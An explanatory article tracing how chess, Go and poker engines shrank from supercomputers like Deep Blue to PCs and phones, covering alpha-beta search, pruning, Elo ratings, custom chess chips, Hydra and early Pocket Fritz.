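# How game-playing AI moved from supercomputers to phones and consumer GPUs

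## What has to shrink for a game program to run on a smaller machine?

The first game programs to beat top professionals needed exceptional machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined 30 general-purpose processors with 480 custom chess chips. Twelve years later Pocket Fritz, a chess program running on a phone, scored 9.5 points out of 10 in a tournament in Argentina. Go and poker programs later moved from large installations to ordinary computers too.

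Chess players call game-playing programs engines. The size of machine an engine needs depends on how many positions it examines before each move and how much calculation each position takes. Developers also train many engines, often on far larger machines than the engines later play on.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine looks ahead by listing the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers, building a tree of future positions. Each position it examines is a node, and the usual measure of search speed is nodes per second. The tree of a chess game is far too large to search to the end, so the engine stops at some depth, counted in plies (one ply is a move by one side), and applies an evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further.

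These scores are traditionally measured in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual values as 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Programmers used to choose all these terms by hand. Many engines now use a neural network instead, a function whose parameters come from training. A more elaborate evaluation function judges each position better but takes longer, so the program can search fewer nodes in the same time.

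The minimax rule passes scores from the bottom of the tree back up. A position takes the highest score among the positions that can follow it when White is to move, and the lowest when Black is to move, because Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. Plain minimax soon requires too much computation as the search gets deeper. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine at or near the top of current rating lists, say its practical limit is eight to ten plies, even at millions of positions per second.

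Alpha-beta search reaches the same choice as minimax with less work. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the resulting positions in pawns from White's side:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +6 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +2 | skipped | skipped | at most +2 |
| C | +1 | skipped | skipped | at most +1 |

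Black will answer A with the first reply, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B holds White to +2. Black's other replies could only lower that figure, so B cannot beat A and the engine skips them. It skips the other replies to C for the same reason. The engine has scored five positions instead of nine and still plays A.

How much alpha-beta search saves over minimax depends on looking at good moves first. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, a search *n* plies deep with *b* moves in every position has *b*^*n* final positions in the worst case, the same as minimax, and *b*^⌈*n*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*n*/2⌋ − 1 in the best case, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A typical chess position has about 35 moves, so a search eight plies deep has about 2.25 trillion final positions in the worst case and 3 million in the best. At a million positions per second, the worst case takes about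 26 days and the best case about three seconds.

Regan reports that engines often come close to the best case, where each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. Modern engines also cut branches that merely look poor. Stockfish's developers say the multiplier for version 15.1 falls to about 1.5 at high depths, but they acknowledge that the engine therefore misses some short forced mates that plain minimax would find.

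Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly instead of searching to a set depth. Each round starts from the current position and chooses moves by their average result so far, plus a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the search adds a new position, estimates who is winning there, and uses that estimate to update the average for every position along the path. When time runs out, the engine usually plays the move it has visited most. Early programs made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game, which is why the method is named after a casino. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi, instead used a neural network both to estimate the winner and to suggest which moves to try first.

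### What an Elo rating measures

Players and engines alike have Elo ratings. The difference *d* between two ratings gives the stronger side's expected score *E* per game, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56 and *E* is 1/1.56, or 0.64. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table with almost the same values, 0.64 and 0.92. Players gain points when they score above expectation and lose points when they score below it. The title of grandmaster requires a rating of 2500. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

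The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who have met one another, directly or through shared opponents. Ratings diverge even between pools of human players. For example, US Chess (2025) recommends adding 100 points to a rating from Quebec before using it in an American tournament.

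Engine rating lists are also separate pools. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives results from volunteers who run games between engines. It rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled order, and at 3829 on a list that uses a different set of starting positions. Neither figure can be used to predict a score against Carlsen, since no humans play in these pools. Regan estimated that the notable human-computer games played under tournament conditions, over some 40 years, number in the low hundreds. More games would hardly help now because, as Stockfish's developers point out, a person would have to take at least a handful of wins and draws from the engine to place it on the human scale.

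Draws shrink rating differences further. The same developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. They consider this a convincing victory, but the winner scored 58.5%, which the formula converts into a lead of only about 60 points.

Self-play ratings mostly measure how well a program beats weaker copies of itself, so they can even put different engines in the wrong order. John Kominek, who tests engines, described a case in De Billoëz's *Real engine ELO* (2026), a discussion on the TalkChess forum. He had versions of Stockfish play one another at up to 2^18 (about 262,000) nodes per move. Above that level, each version played only copies of itself with different node budgets. Versions 10 and 11 reached ratings above 4000, while the stronger versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. Version 10 was also rated somewhat above version 11, although version 11 scored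 55.6% against it in 648 games at equal node counts. Kominek found that the newer versions could always draw from some of the starting positions, which limits how much higher a copy with more nodes can be rated.

### Training compute and playing compute

Training compute is the computation used once to produce a program's learned parameters or strategy. Playing compute is the computation used to choose moves during a game, and it is the only part a phone has to supply. It equals the number of nodes searched multiplied by the work per node, so halving either one halves the total. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that one small network for the board game Hex uses about 4.1 million arithmetic operations per node, so a search of 64 nodes takes about 264 million operations per move.

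A game program can use less compute when playing if it has used more in training. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, each on a single consumer graphics card, and then varied how many nodes they searched when playing. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in playing compute at the same Elo, until the search was down to a single node. This surprised Jones, who had assumed that improving play took much less compute during a game than during training. His explanation is that a search during play has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all of them. Nine-by-nine Hex is a small game, and the ratio may well be different in chess or Go.

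Training compute can also fall while the compute needed for each move stays the same. A better training method may produce an equally strong network of the same size from fewer practice games. KataGo, a Go program from 2019, is the best-known example.

Efficient training and fast play can require networks of different sizes. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that in the simple games Connect Four and Pentago, the best use of a given amount of training computation is to train a large network and stop well before it has finished improving. If the same holds for chess and Go, AlphaZero could have played better after the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. Such a network would also have needed more computation per move, a serious drawback in timed games. Someone building an engine for a phone therefore has reason to train a small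 network for longer, even though this is a less efficient way to train.

Memory is a separate limit. The tables of perfect play for all chess positions with up to seven pieces fill 140 terabytes in the format Regan describes. They don't fit on a phone, but an engine can play without them.

### Two measures of progress

An improved engine can play better on the same hardware or equally well on less powerful hardware. Stockfish's developers reported both for version 17. It gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16 in direct tests, and it analysed games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

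The second measure is the one that matters for small machines, because a slower processor has much the same effect as less thinking time. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, would play as well as the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Given the full time, a machine a thousand times slower would search about as many positions. The estimate is not based on a match against a champion.

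People who run rating lists must carefully control for hardware when they measure engine strength. The group that Banks reports for adjusts thinking times on its two main lists to match one reference processor. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which also tests engines on standard machines, recorded a jump in 2008 equal to four years of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to some programs moving to a faster computer just as a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

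*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 essay, estimates how much hardware a chess engine needs to play at a given strength. Its author limited the number of nodes Stockfish 8 could search, measured the loss of strength over 10,000 simulated matches, and converted the node counts into processor speeds. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, at roughly the speed of a 1994 desktop PC. The author puts the error in the computing estimates at perhaps 20%. The ratings are more doubtful, because the calculation starts from an engine rating list and treats its ratings as equivalent to human ones.

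No fixed rate converts Elo gains into hardware savings. Ken Thompson found that his chess machine Belle gained about 200 Elo points for each extra ply at shallow depths, but Regan notes that a later experiment showed smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. The same 50-point improvement can therefore save much more hardware at one level of play than at another.

The Stockfish 8 experiment is an example of hardware overhang, in which existing machines could already support a capability but the algorithms for it are missing. If the experiment's estimate is right, desktop PCs in 1994 were fast enough for world-championship chess, but nobody had the program. Writers on AI use the term in several ways, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* advises them to define it or avoid it. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the term also means that there is enough hardware to run many powerful systems as soon as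 the software for one arrives. A reader of the 2020 essay cautioned that a better program proves there was an overhang when the older one appeared, but doesn't show whether any remains today.

### Milestones

| System | Game | Year | Machine it played on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess | 1997 | IBM supercomputer with 480 chess chips |
| Deep Fritz | Chess | 2006 | Desktop PC |
| Pocket Fritz 4 | Chess | 2009 | Mobile phone |
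| AlphaGo | Go | 2016 | Cluster in Google's data centres |
| Pluribus | Poker | 2019 | One server with two processors |
| KataGo | Go | 2019 | One graphics card |
| Stockfish 12 | Chess | 2020 | Ordinary PC or phone processor |

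## Why did beating the world chess champion in 1997 take custom chips?

In the 1970s, the best way to improve a chess program was to run it on a faster computer. Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, reached the level of a strong amateur on a Cyber 176 supercomputer. On its usual machine, which was a tenth as fast, it played more than 200 rating points worse, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995). But supercomputers cost millions of dollars and weren't designed for chess. A machine built only to play chess offered more speed for far less money.

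Ken Thompson and Joe Condon began building a chess machine called Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions per second, and it cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Supercomputers of the time could examine about 5,000, according to an estimate in *a short history of computer chess*. In 1982 Belle became the first computer to play at the level of a US national master.

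### Chess rules in circuits

A general-purpose processor finds the moves in a position by running a long series of instructions, while a chess chip can examine all 64 squares at once. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips in Deep Blue, describes a grid with one small circuit per square, wired together along the lines on which pieces move. The basic method came from Belle, an earlier chess machine.

To find a capture, the chip sends a signal from each piece of the side to move to the squares that piece attacks. Signals from bishops, rooks and queens pass through empty squares. The circuits select the most valuable enemy piece that receives a signal. Signals then go back from that piece's square along every line from which a piece could attack it, and the circuits select the least valuable attacker. The chip therefore tries a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn, which gives alpha-beta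 search the good move order it needs without a separate sorting step.

Evaluating positions also suits custom hardware. Deep Blue's chip added up the values of the pieces and a few other large terms in a single clock cycle. A slower circuit then scanned the board one column at a time to assess features such as king safety and pawn structure. The scan took 11 cycles, but at normal search depths only about 15% of positions needed it. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) point out in *Deep Blue* that, unlike an ordinary program's evaluation function, the chip's took a fixed time however many of its terms were used.

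The chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second on about one watt. It needed about ten clock cycles per position on average, so it reached that speed with a clock of 20 to 25 million cycles per second, about a fifth the rate of the general-purpose processors beside it.

### How much strength did speed buy?

Thompson used Belle to measure how much looking further ahead improved its play. In an experiment published in 1982, he played versions of the machine against each other in 20-game matches, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. The four-ply version beat the three-ply version 16–4, and the five-ply version beat the four-ply version 14½–5½. Up to eight plies, the average gain was 246 rating points per ply. He and Condon then had every version from four to nine plies play every other, again over 20 games, and the average gain was 217 points per ply.

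If each extra ply takes six times the work, or 2.6 doublings of speed, the two experiments give about 95 and 84 points per doubling. Thompson gave the rule as a hundred points per doubling in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005). His rough calculations when he did the work suggested that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class.

Twenty games are too few to support such a rule. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reanalysed the Belle matches and similar experiments by others, and found none of the measured differences statistically reliable. The 14½–5½ result corresponds to a lead of 168 rating points, but by Heinz's error formula the true lead could be from about 20 to 430. He recommended at least 1,000 games per match. His own experiment used 17,150 games between copies of Fritz 6, a commercial program, at depths of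 five to 12 plies. It showed that each extra ply did bring a smaller gain than the last, because the deeper version won less often and drew more.

Belle's gains from deeper search had also seemed to shrink at the greatest depths Thompson tried. Hsu and colleagues saw no such decline when faster machines arrived. Hitech and Deep Thought played well above the level that Belle's results predicted for their speed. The designers guessed that Belle might not have been tuned for deep search, or that the newer machines might have gained from following promising lines further than others.

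### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu began building his own chess machine in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. He fitted a refined version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip of 36,000 transistors, described in *A two-million moves/sec CMOS single chip chess move generator* (Hsu, 1987). The chip went into ChipTest, which searched about 500,000 positions per second, and then into Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament.

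IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989. That October, Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in an exhibition match, and the team worked out how much faster a machine would have to be to play him on equal terms. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's. The team added 200 points because he had studied the computer's games, for a total gap of 550. At Belle's rate of improvement per ply, closing that gap would take roughly three more plies of search. Each ply required about six times the speed, so three required 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times Deep Thought's 700,000 positions per second, or about 150 million.

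The machines that followed moved towards that target mainly by adding chips, as the summary by Campbell and colleagues shows:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000, later 400,000–500,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
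| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

The first version of Deep Blue met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. The score was 2–2 after four games, but Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. Hsu said Kasparov won because he had found the machine's weaknesses and because speed could not make up for gaps in its chess knowledge.

For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. They could also change the weight of each feature between games, in case Kasparov found another weakness.

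In early 1997, a hardware fault slowed one of the new chips to 7% to 14% of its normal speed, making it about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. It still won all ten games against two of the top PC programs. Since the speeds were about equal, the chip's advantage must have come from how it evaluated positions and searched. Hsu did not take the result as a measure of strength against people, because the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the programs.

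### How software and chips shared the search

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer whose general-purpose processors each controlled 16 chess chips. IBM called these processors nodes, but they are not the nodes of a search tree.

In a 12-ply search, a master processor searched the first four plies in software, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then searched these positions four plies deeper, multiplying the number by about another thousand, and the chips searched the last four plies. Each chip then ran a quiescence search, following captures and certain checks beyond that depth until the position was quiet, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. The software examined less than 1% of all positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth.

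This division let the team use elaborate rules near the top of the tree, where they took little time. The software gave each side credit when a line contained forced moves, such as the only good answer to a threat. When a side had enough credit, the search went deeper along that line. Forcing lines could reach about 40 plies, while the rest of the search stopped near 12. Campbell and colleagues found that these extensions typically reduced the ordinary search depth by two plies. Even so, a three-minute search covered every line to an average of 12.2 plies, within the range Thompson had guessed would be world class.

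If all 480 chips had worked without pause, they would have searched about a billion positions per second. Hsu gives the sustained speed as 200 million. The later paper reports a lower average of 126 million for searches longer than a minute during the match. It gives speeds of about 100 million in tactical positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones.

Much of the chips' work was redundant, because alpha-beta search uses earlier results to decide what to skip, and hundreds of chips searching at once don't yet have those results. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that overall efficiency was about 8% in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. At those rates, 480 chips did the useful work of roughly 40 to 60. The team knew the parallel search could be improved, but left it largely unchanged after 1996 to concentrate on evaluation.

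### Eight trillion instructions per second

Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. At 200 million positions per second:

40,000 × 200,000,000 = 8,000,000,000,000

A general-purpose computer would have had to run 8 trillion instructions per second to match Deep Blue, and 100 billion per second to match one of its chips at full speed.

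The 40,000 is the top of a wide range. In slides for a talk, Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, put one chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions per second, which works out at 10,000 to 40,000 per position. In 1995 the team had estimated only 2,000 to 3,000, for an earlier chip with about two thirds as many transistors. The choice of search speed matters as well:

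| Instructions per position | At 126 million positions per second | At 200 million positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.3 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 1.3 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 40,000 | 5 trillion | 8 trillion |

These are estimates of the computing power needed to imitate the chips, which is more than a program would need to play equally well. The chip worked out all the possible moves each time it had to produce one, because doing so in silicon took no extra time, but a programmer would never write software that way. If the PC programs that lost to the faulty chip matched its speed, they searched about 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. On a 180 MHz processor, that leaves about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles per position. They used far less computation per position than Hsu's figure would suggest, but also much less chess knowledge.

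Even on this less demanding basis, searching 200 million positions per second would have taken roughly 600 to 1,400 such PCs, before counting the efficiency lost by splitting the search among them. Custom chips were the practical choice in 1997 for a team that wanted that speed and 8,000 evaluation features. Later programs reached the same level of play on a desktop by examining far fewer positions.

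### What the design gave up

Once the factory had made the chips, the team could change the weights of features in the evaluation function but could not add new features. This limit had already caused problems in Deep Thought 2, whose hardware could not recognise the often drawn endings in which the two sides have bishops on opposite-coloured squares. The team corrected for this in software, but the correction slowed the whole system and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. The new chip's 8,000 features made such gaps less likely, but the team had to set thousands of weights, mostly by hand.

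The search on the chip was simple as well. It had no transposition table, a store of results that saves a program from searching the same position again when it arises through a different order of moves. The software had one, which reduced the loss. The chip could report only whether a position was better or worse than a given value, so the software sometimes had to start several searches to get an exact score. Hsu mentions some evidence that Deep Blue would have played significantly better if the chip's part of the search had also used the software's full set of extensions, but he judged that too risky to build in the time available.

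The team also left out null-move pruning, which later became standard in chess programs. A program using this method searches the position as if the side to move had passed its turn. If that side still does so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program abandons the line. When the team designed the hardware, they found the early research on such methods unconvincing, and they wanted to guarantee that the machine would examine every line to a minimum depth. Deep Blue did use null moves to detect threats, and it had some milder forms of pruning. By 2001 Campbell and colleagues thought more pruning might have improved the search significantly.

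Each chip had a connection for an external programmable circuit that could have supplied new evaluation terms, a transposition table and null-move search. The team ran out of time and never used it.

### A match decided by the last game

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in their May 1997 rematch. The score was level before the sixth and last game, which Kasparov resigned. Based on Kasparov's rating of around 2815, Hsu estimated Deep Blue's performance rating at about 2875, but warned against taking this seriously after so few games. The same calculation would have given 2815 if the last game had been a draw, and about 2757 if Kasparov had won it.

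The 1997 machine never played another game in its full form, so its rating rests on six games against one opponent. The team also adjusted the evaluation weights between games, so Kasparov did not face quite the same program throughout. The 1996 match had been level after four games before he pulled ahead, and a longer rematch might have gone either way.

Better evidence of Deep Blue's general strength comes from Deep Blue Jr., a version with 24 chips. It outscored the grandmasters who worked on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s, by more than three to one. Hsu concluded that it played at above 2700, among the ten best players in the world. Those games were private and against the team's own advisers, but Deep Blue Jr. also beat two outside grandmasters, Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde, by 1½–½ each. These results make it reasonable to place the full machine among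 the world's strongest players in 1997, though the match with Kasparov was too short to establish that it was stronger than him.

Hsu expected the next step to be a better chess chip. Deep Blue's chips were made with an old manufacturing process, and he calculated that a new design made with a more recent process could search about 30 million positions per second. In 1999 he was setting up a company to sell such a chip to consumers, and he thought a desktop computer with the chip might beat the world champion as early as 2000.

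## How did ordinary PCs overtake the special-purpose chess machines?

PC programs made up for their slower search by skipping most of the positions that Deep Blue would have examined. Deep Blue searched 100 to 200 million positions per second in 1997. In 2006, a new home PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo processor managed 4.45 million per second on a chess benchmark, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*, a programmer's blog post. That same year, a PC program beat the reigning world champion.

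### How skipping moves buys depth

The effective branching factor is the number by which the work grows when a search goes one ply deeper. In chess, alpha-beta search with good move ordering brings it down to about 6. If the factor is *b*, a search *d* plies deep examines about *b*^*d* positions, so *N* positions buy a depth of

d = log N / log b

A small change in *b* makes a large difference:

| Effective branching factor | Depth reached with 10 million positions | Positions needed for 12 plies |
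|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.0 plies | 2.2 billion |
| 4 | 11.6 plies | 17 million |
| 3 | 14.7 plies | 530,000 |
| 2 | 23.3 plies | 4,096 |

By this formula, searching for three minutes at 200 million positions per second with a factor of 6 gives a depth of 13.6 plies. The home PC, 45 times slower, would reach 11.4 plies at the same factor. To match 13.6 plies, it would only have to lower its factor to about 4.5. Regan puts the factor for later engines below 2, which is lower than the PC programs of 2006 needed and probably lower than they achieved.

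The comparison makes the PC look somewhat better than it was. A program that lowers its branching factor by skipping or shortening lines has not searched every line to the depth it reports, so each of its plies is worth less than one of Deep Blue's.

### Four ways to search less

Move ordering comes first because the other savings depend on it. A program searches to one ply, then two, then three, and uses the results of each round to sort the moves for the next. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 6, all the earlier rounds together take about a fifth as much work as the last one. Programs also store "killer" moves. If a knight fork refutes one of White's moves, the program tries the same fork first against White's other moves.

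Deep Blue's chips lacked hash tables, also called transposition tables. To index such a table, a program usually assigns a random 64-bit number to each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, with 13 more numbers for the side to move, castling rights and en passant captures. It combines the numbers that apply to a position using exclusive-or, an operation in which applying the same number twice cancels it out. After a knight move, the program only has to cancel the number for the old square, apply the one for the new square and switch the side to move. It uses the result to find where to look in the table. If the table holds a score for the same position from a deep enough search, the program can skip searching the moves that follow.

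Null-move pruning, which Deep Blue's team left out, saves work by letting one side pass. Suppose the program has found a line for Black that holds White to +1 and is now examining an alternative for Black, with White to move. It lets White pass, so that Black moves twice in a row, and searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If White still gets at least +1, a real move would almost certainly do as well or better, so Black has no reason to choose the alternative and the program drops it. When each extra ply multiplies the work by six, a test two plies shallower takes about a thirty-sixth as much work as a full search.

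The test gives wrong answers in zugzwang, where every legal move worsens the position and passing would be better. Zugzwang occurs mostly in endgames, where programs can often recognise the danger in advance and search normally.

Late move reductions shorten the search of moves near the bottom of the sorted list. If the ordering is good, the best move is usually among the first few. The program searches those to full depth and the rest three or four plies less, which at a branching factor of 6 takes at most 1/216 of the work. If a late move scores unexpectedly well, the program searches it again to full depth. According to Regan, reductions of this size are enough to bring the effective branching factor below 2. However, the program may take longer to find a strong move that looks unlikely. If it halves the depth for late moves, it may not find a mate six plies away until its main search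 reaches 12 plies.

Deep Blue's designers wanted to guarantee a minimum search depth for every line. Null-move pruning and late move reductions give up that guarantee to search other lines more deeply. A more thorough opponent could in theory exploit what they miss, but the extra depth was worth more in practice. Regan credits these two methods with much of the gain that came from software.

PC processors also became better suited to chess. A 64-bit processor can store one bit for each square of the board in a single number and work on all 64 at once. In Regan's example, it takes two machine cycles to update how far a rook can move along a rank after another piece blocks it. Examining every square at once had been one of the main advantages of chess chips.

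### Hydra

The last major chess machine with special hardware began as a commercial product. In 2000 Ken Thompson, who had built Belle, and Frederic Friedel of the software company ChessBase asked the Austrian programmer Christian Donninger to combine a chess program with a hardware card. The resulting machine, Brutus, played its first move in October 2001. Mracek (2004), in *Zu Besuch bei Christian „Chrilly“ Donninger*, reports that two years later the market for a 700-euro chess chip was too small to fund further work, and the project would have to stop unless a match with Kasparov brought it attention.

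The PAL Group, an Abu Dhabi company, took over development. Its engineers had tried the leading PC programs on their own computer clusters. They then chose Donninger's design, partly because Brutus had beaten the PC program Fritz at a tournament in Graz. The project manager, Ali Nasir Mohammed, said in ChessBase's *All about the Hydra chess project* (2004) that the company also wanted experience with fast, fairly cheap hardware for work such as matching fingerprints and DNA.

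The new machine, Hydra, used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. Donninger and Lorenz (2004) describe how a cluster of ordinary processors searched the upper part of the tree and the FPGA cards searched the positions near the bottom. Deep Blue had divided its work similarly. The cards could also apply more chess knowledge without slowing down.

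In August 2004 Hydra played eight games against Shredder, a PC program that had won several world computer championships. In the fifth game, a faulty evaluation rule about bishops on opposite-coloured squares caused Hydra to make a bad move and draw. Donninger corrected the rule before the match ended. Hydra won 5½–2½, according to ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi*, but it had 16 processors as well as its cards, while Shredder had four processors. The result is therefore weak evidence of which design gave better value for money.

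Hydra's best-known match was against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, in London in June 2005. Hydra won five games and drew one. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reports that Adams received $10,000 of the $145,000 paid out.

Publicity for the match, reprinted by Chess Scotland (2005), described Hydra as a cluster of 64 processors that analysed 200 million moves per second. Ulf Lorenz, one of Hydra's developers, gives lower figures in the University of Siegen's *HYDRA*. Each card searched about 5 million positions per second, and 32 processors together worked about 17 times as fast as one. That makes about 85 million useful positions per second, or about 120 million including redundant work. Based on the Deep Blue team's efficiency estimates, Deep Blue's 480 chips did useful work equivalent to about 80 to 140 million positions per second. Hydra came close to that with a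 fifteenth as many chips.

Hydra's score of 5½ out of 6 against Adams, who was rated 2741, gives a performance rating of about 3160. If Adams had drawn one of the games he lost, it would have been about 3020. Regan separately rated the quality of the moves by comparing them with analysis from Rybka 3, a later PC engine, and also got 3160 (±115) for Hydra, with 2825 (±175) for Adams. Adams therefore seems to have lost heavily while playing at about his usual level. Regan warns that his method is less precise above 3000 and partly measures how closely a player resembles Rybka.

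### A PC beats the world champion

PC programs were not far behind Hydra. Regan lists two events at Bilbao, in 2004 and 2005, in which computers played grandmasters. Across both events, Hydra scored 6½ points, Fritz 5½ and Junior 4½, each from eight games.

The best human players had held their own until then. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, the multiprocessor version of Fritz, in 2002. Kasparov drew matches with Deep Junior and another version of Fritz in 2003. A Coding Horror post written shortly before Kramnik's next match quoted and agreed with the statistician Jeff Sonas's view that the top 200 players were not losing ground to computers. The post also expressed doubt that faster hardware and better algorithms would bring meaningful gains from then on.

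In 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the reigning world champion, 4–2 in a rematch in Bonn. A Core 2 Duo home PC of that year had about a forty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed on the Fritz benchmark.

The score corresponds to a rating lead of 120 points, but chance can strongly affect the result of a six-game match. Regan's analysis of the moves also puts Deep Fritz ahead, at 2985 to Kramnik's 2740. These estimates have error margins of 160 and 265 points, so their ranges overlap, and the match alone cannot establish that the program was stronger. The match did show that a PC could compete at this level.

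### Rybka and the end of Hydra

By then Deep Fritz was no longer the strongest PC program. Rybka, written by Vasik Rajlich, had won the Paderborn computer tournament at the end of 2005, after Hydra had won the two previous editions. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses this rating to date when computers passed the best humans.

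The Swedish ratings come from thousands of games between programs, played on standard hardware at tournament speed, so they are a better record of progress than a few exhibition matches. But a 51-point lead over a human rating could easily come from a mismatch between the two scales. The date is still plausible, because the Bonn match took place in the same year.

The list also shows how steadily PC chess improved. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of normal progress. Even the 2008 jump was partly due to hardware. The average program on the list gained 120 points when the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon to a 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600. But other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded large jumps, so the new Deep Rybka 3 must have contributed too.

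The date when PC programs passed Hydra is less certain. *Hydra vs. Todays Top*, a forum discussion (Werewolf, Ovyron and swami, 2022), quotes the engine developer Larry Kaufman as recalling that Rybka became stronger than Hydra around 2007. Werewolf, who attended the Adams match, remembered Hydra as much stronger than anything else in 2005. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the PC program Crafty, thought Hydra had never been as strong as the best programs on multiprocessor PCs. Nobody in these discussions cites a controlled match.

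Hydra played its last known game in June 2006, and it is unclear why the project ended. In *FPGA chess* (matthewlai), another forum discussion, one member assumed that Donninger gave up because Rybka had beaten Hydra easily, but he offered no evidence. Lorenz mentions only the wider move of computer chess to standard hardware, driven by better processors and software.

### The cost of a chess chip

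A custom chip has a high initial cost however few copies the maker sells. The engineer who started the FPGA discussion gave rough figures of $1 million to develop a custom chip and $1 for each copy, against $100 and $10 for an FPGA. For *n* copies, the costs are equal when

1,000,000 + n = 100 + 10n

which gives about 111,000 copies. Brutus's backers had already found too few buyers for a chess chip. A mistake in a custom chip is also expensive to correct, and a new search method may require a new chip.

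FPGAs avoid the cost of a new chip, but engineers still have to design the circuits. Sending data from the main processor to a card also causes a delay. The same engineer pointed out that evaluating a single position on a card would take longer than evaluating it on the main processor. Designers therefore had to put a small search on the card as well, and improving that part of the search meant changing the circuits. Hyatt concluded that FPGAs were no longer worth the effort.

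A PC programmer could test a new idea by changing the code and playing some games. Coding Horror reports that Zappa and Fruit, which finished first and second in a world computer championship, were each written by a graduate student working alone for less than two years.

These programmers also got faster hardware without designing it, because the whole PC market paid for new processors. In 2000 P.ConNerS, an earlier program by Lorenz, won a grandmaster tournament on a cluster of 160 Pentium II processors, searching 3.5 to 5 million positions per second. Six years later the Core 2 Duo home PC was as fast. Matching Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second would have taken roughly 600 to 1,400 PCs in 1997. By January 2006, 24 machines with four processor cores each would have been enough, according to an estimate quoted by Coding Horror.

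## When did a phone become stronger than any human chess player?

In 2009 a phone played at roughly the level of the best human players, and by 2014 phones were almost certainly stronger than any human. The evidence for 2009 comes mainly from one small tournament in Argentina, and the evidence for 2014 comes from games against a desktop program.

### Palmtop programs

The software company ChessBase released the first Pocket Fritz in 2001 for Pocket PCs, handheld computers that ran a version of Windows. In a magazine review of Pocket Fritz 2, Mackey (2003) guessed that its rating was about 2450, roughly 300 points below the desktop program Deep Fritz.

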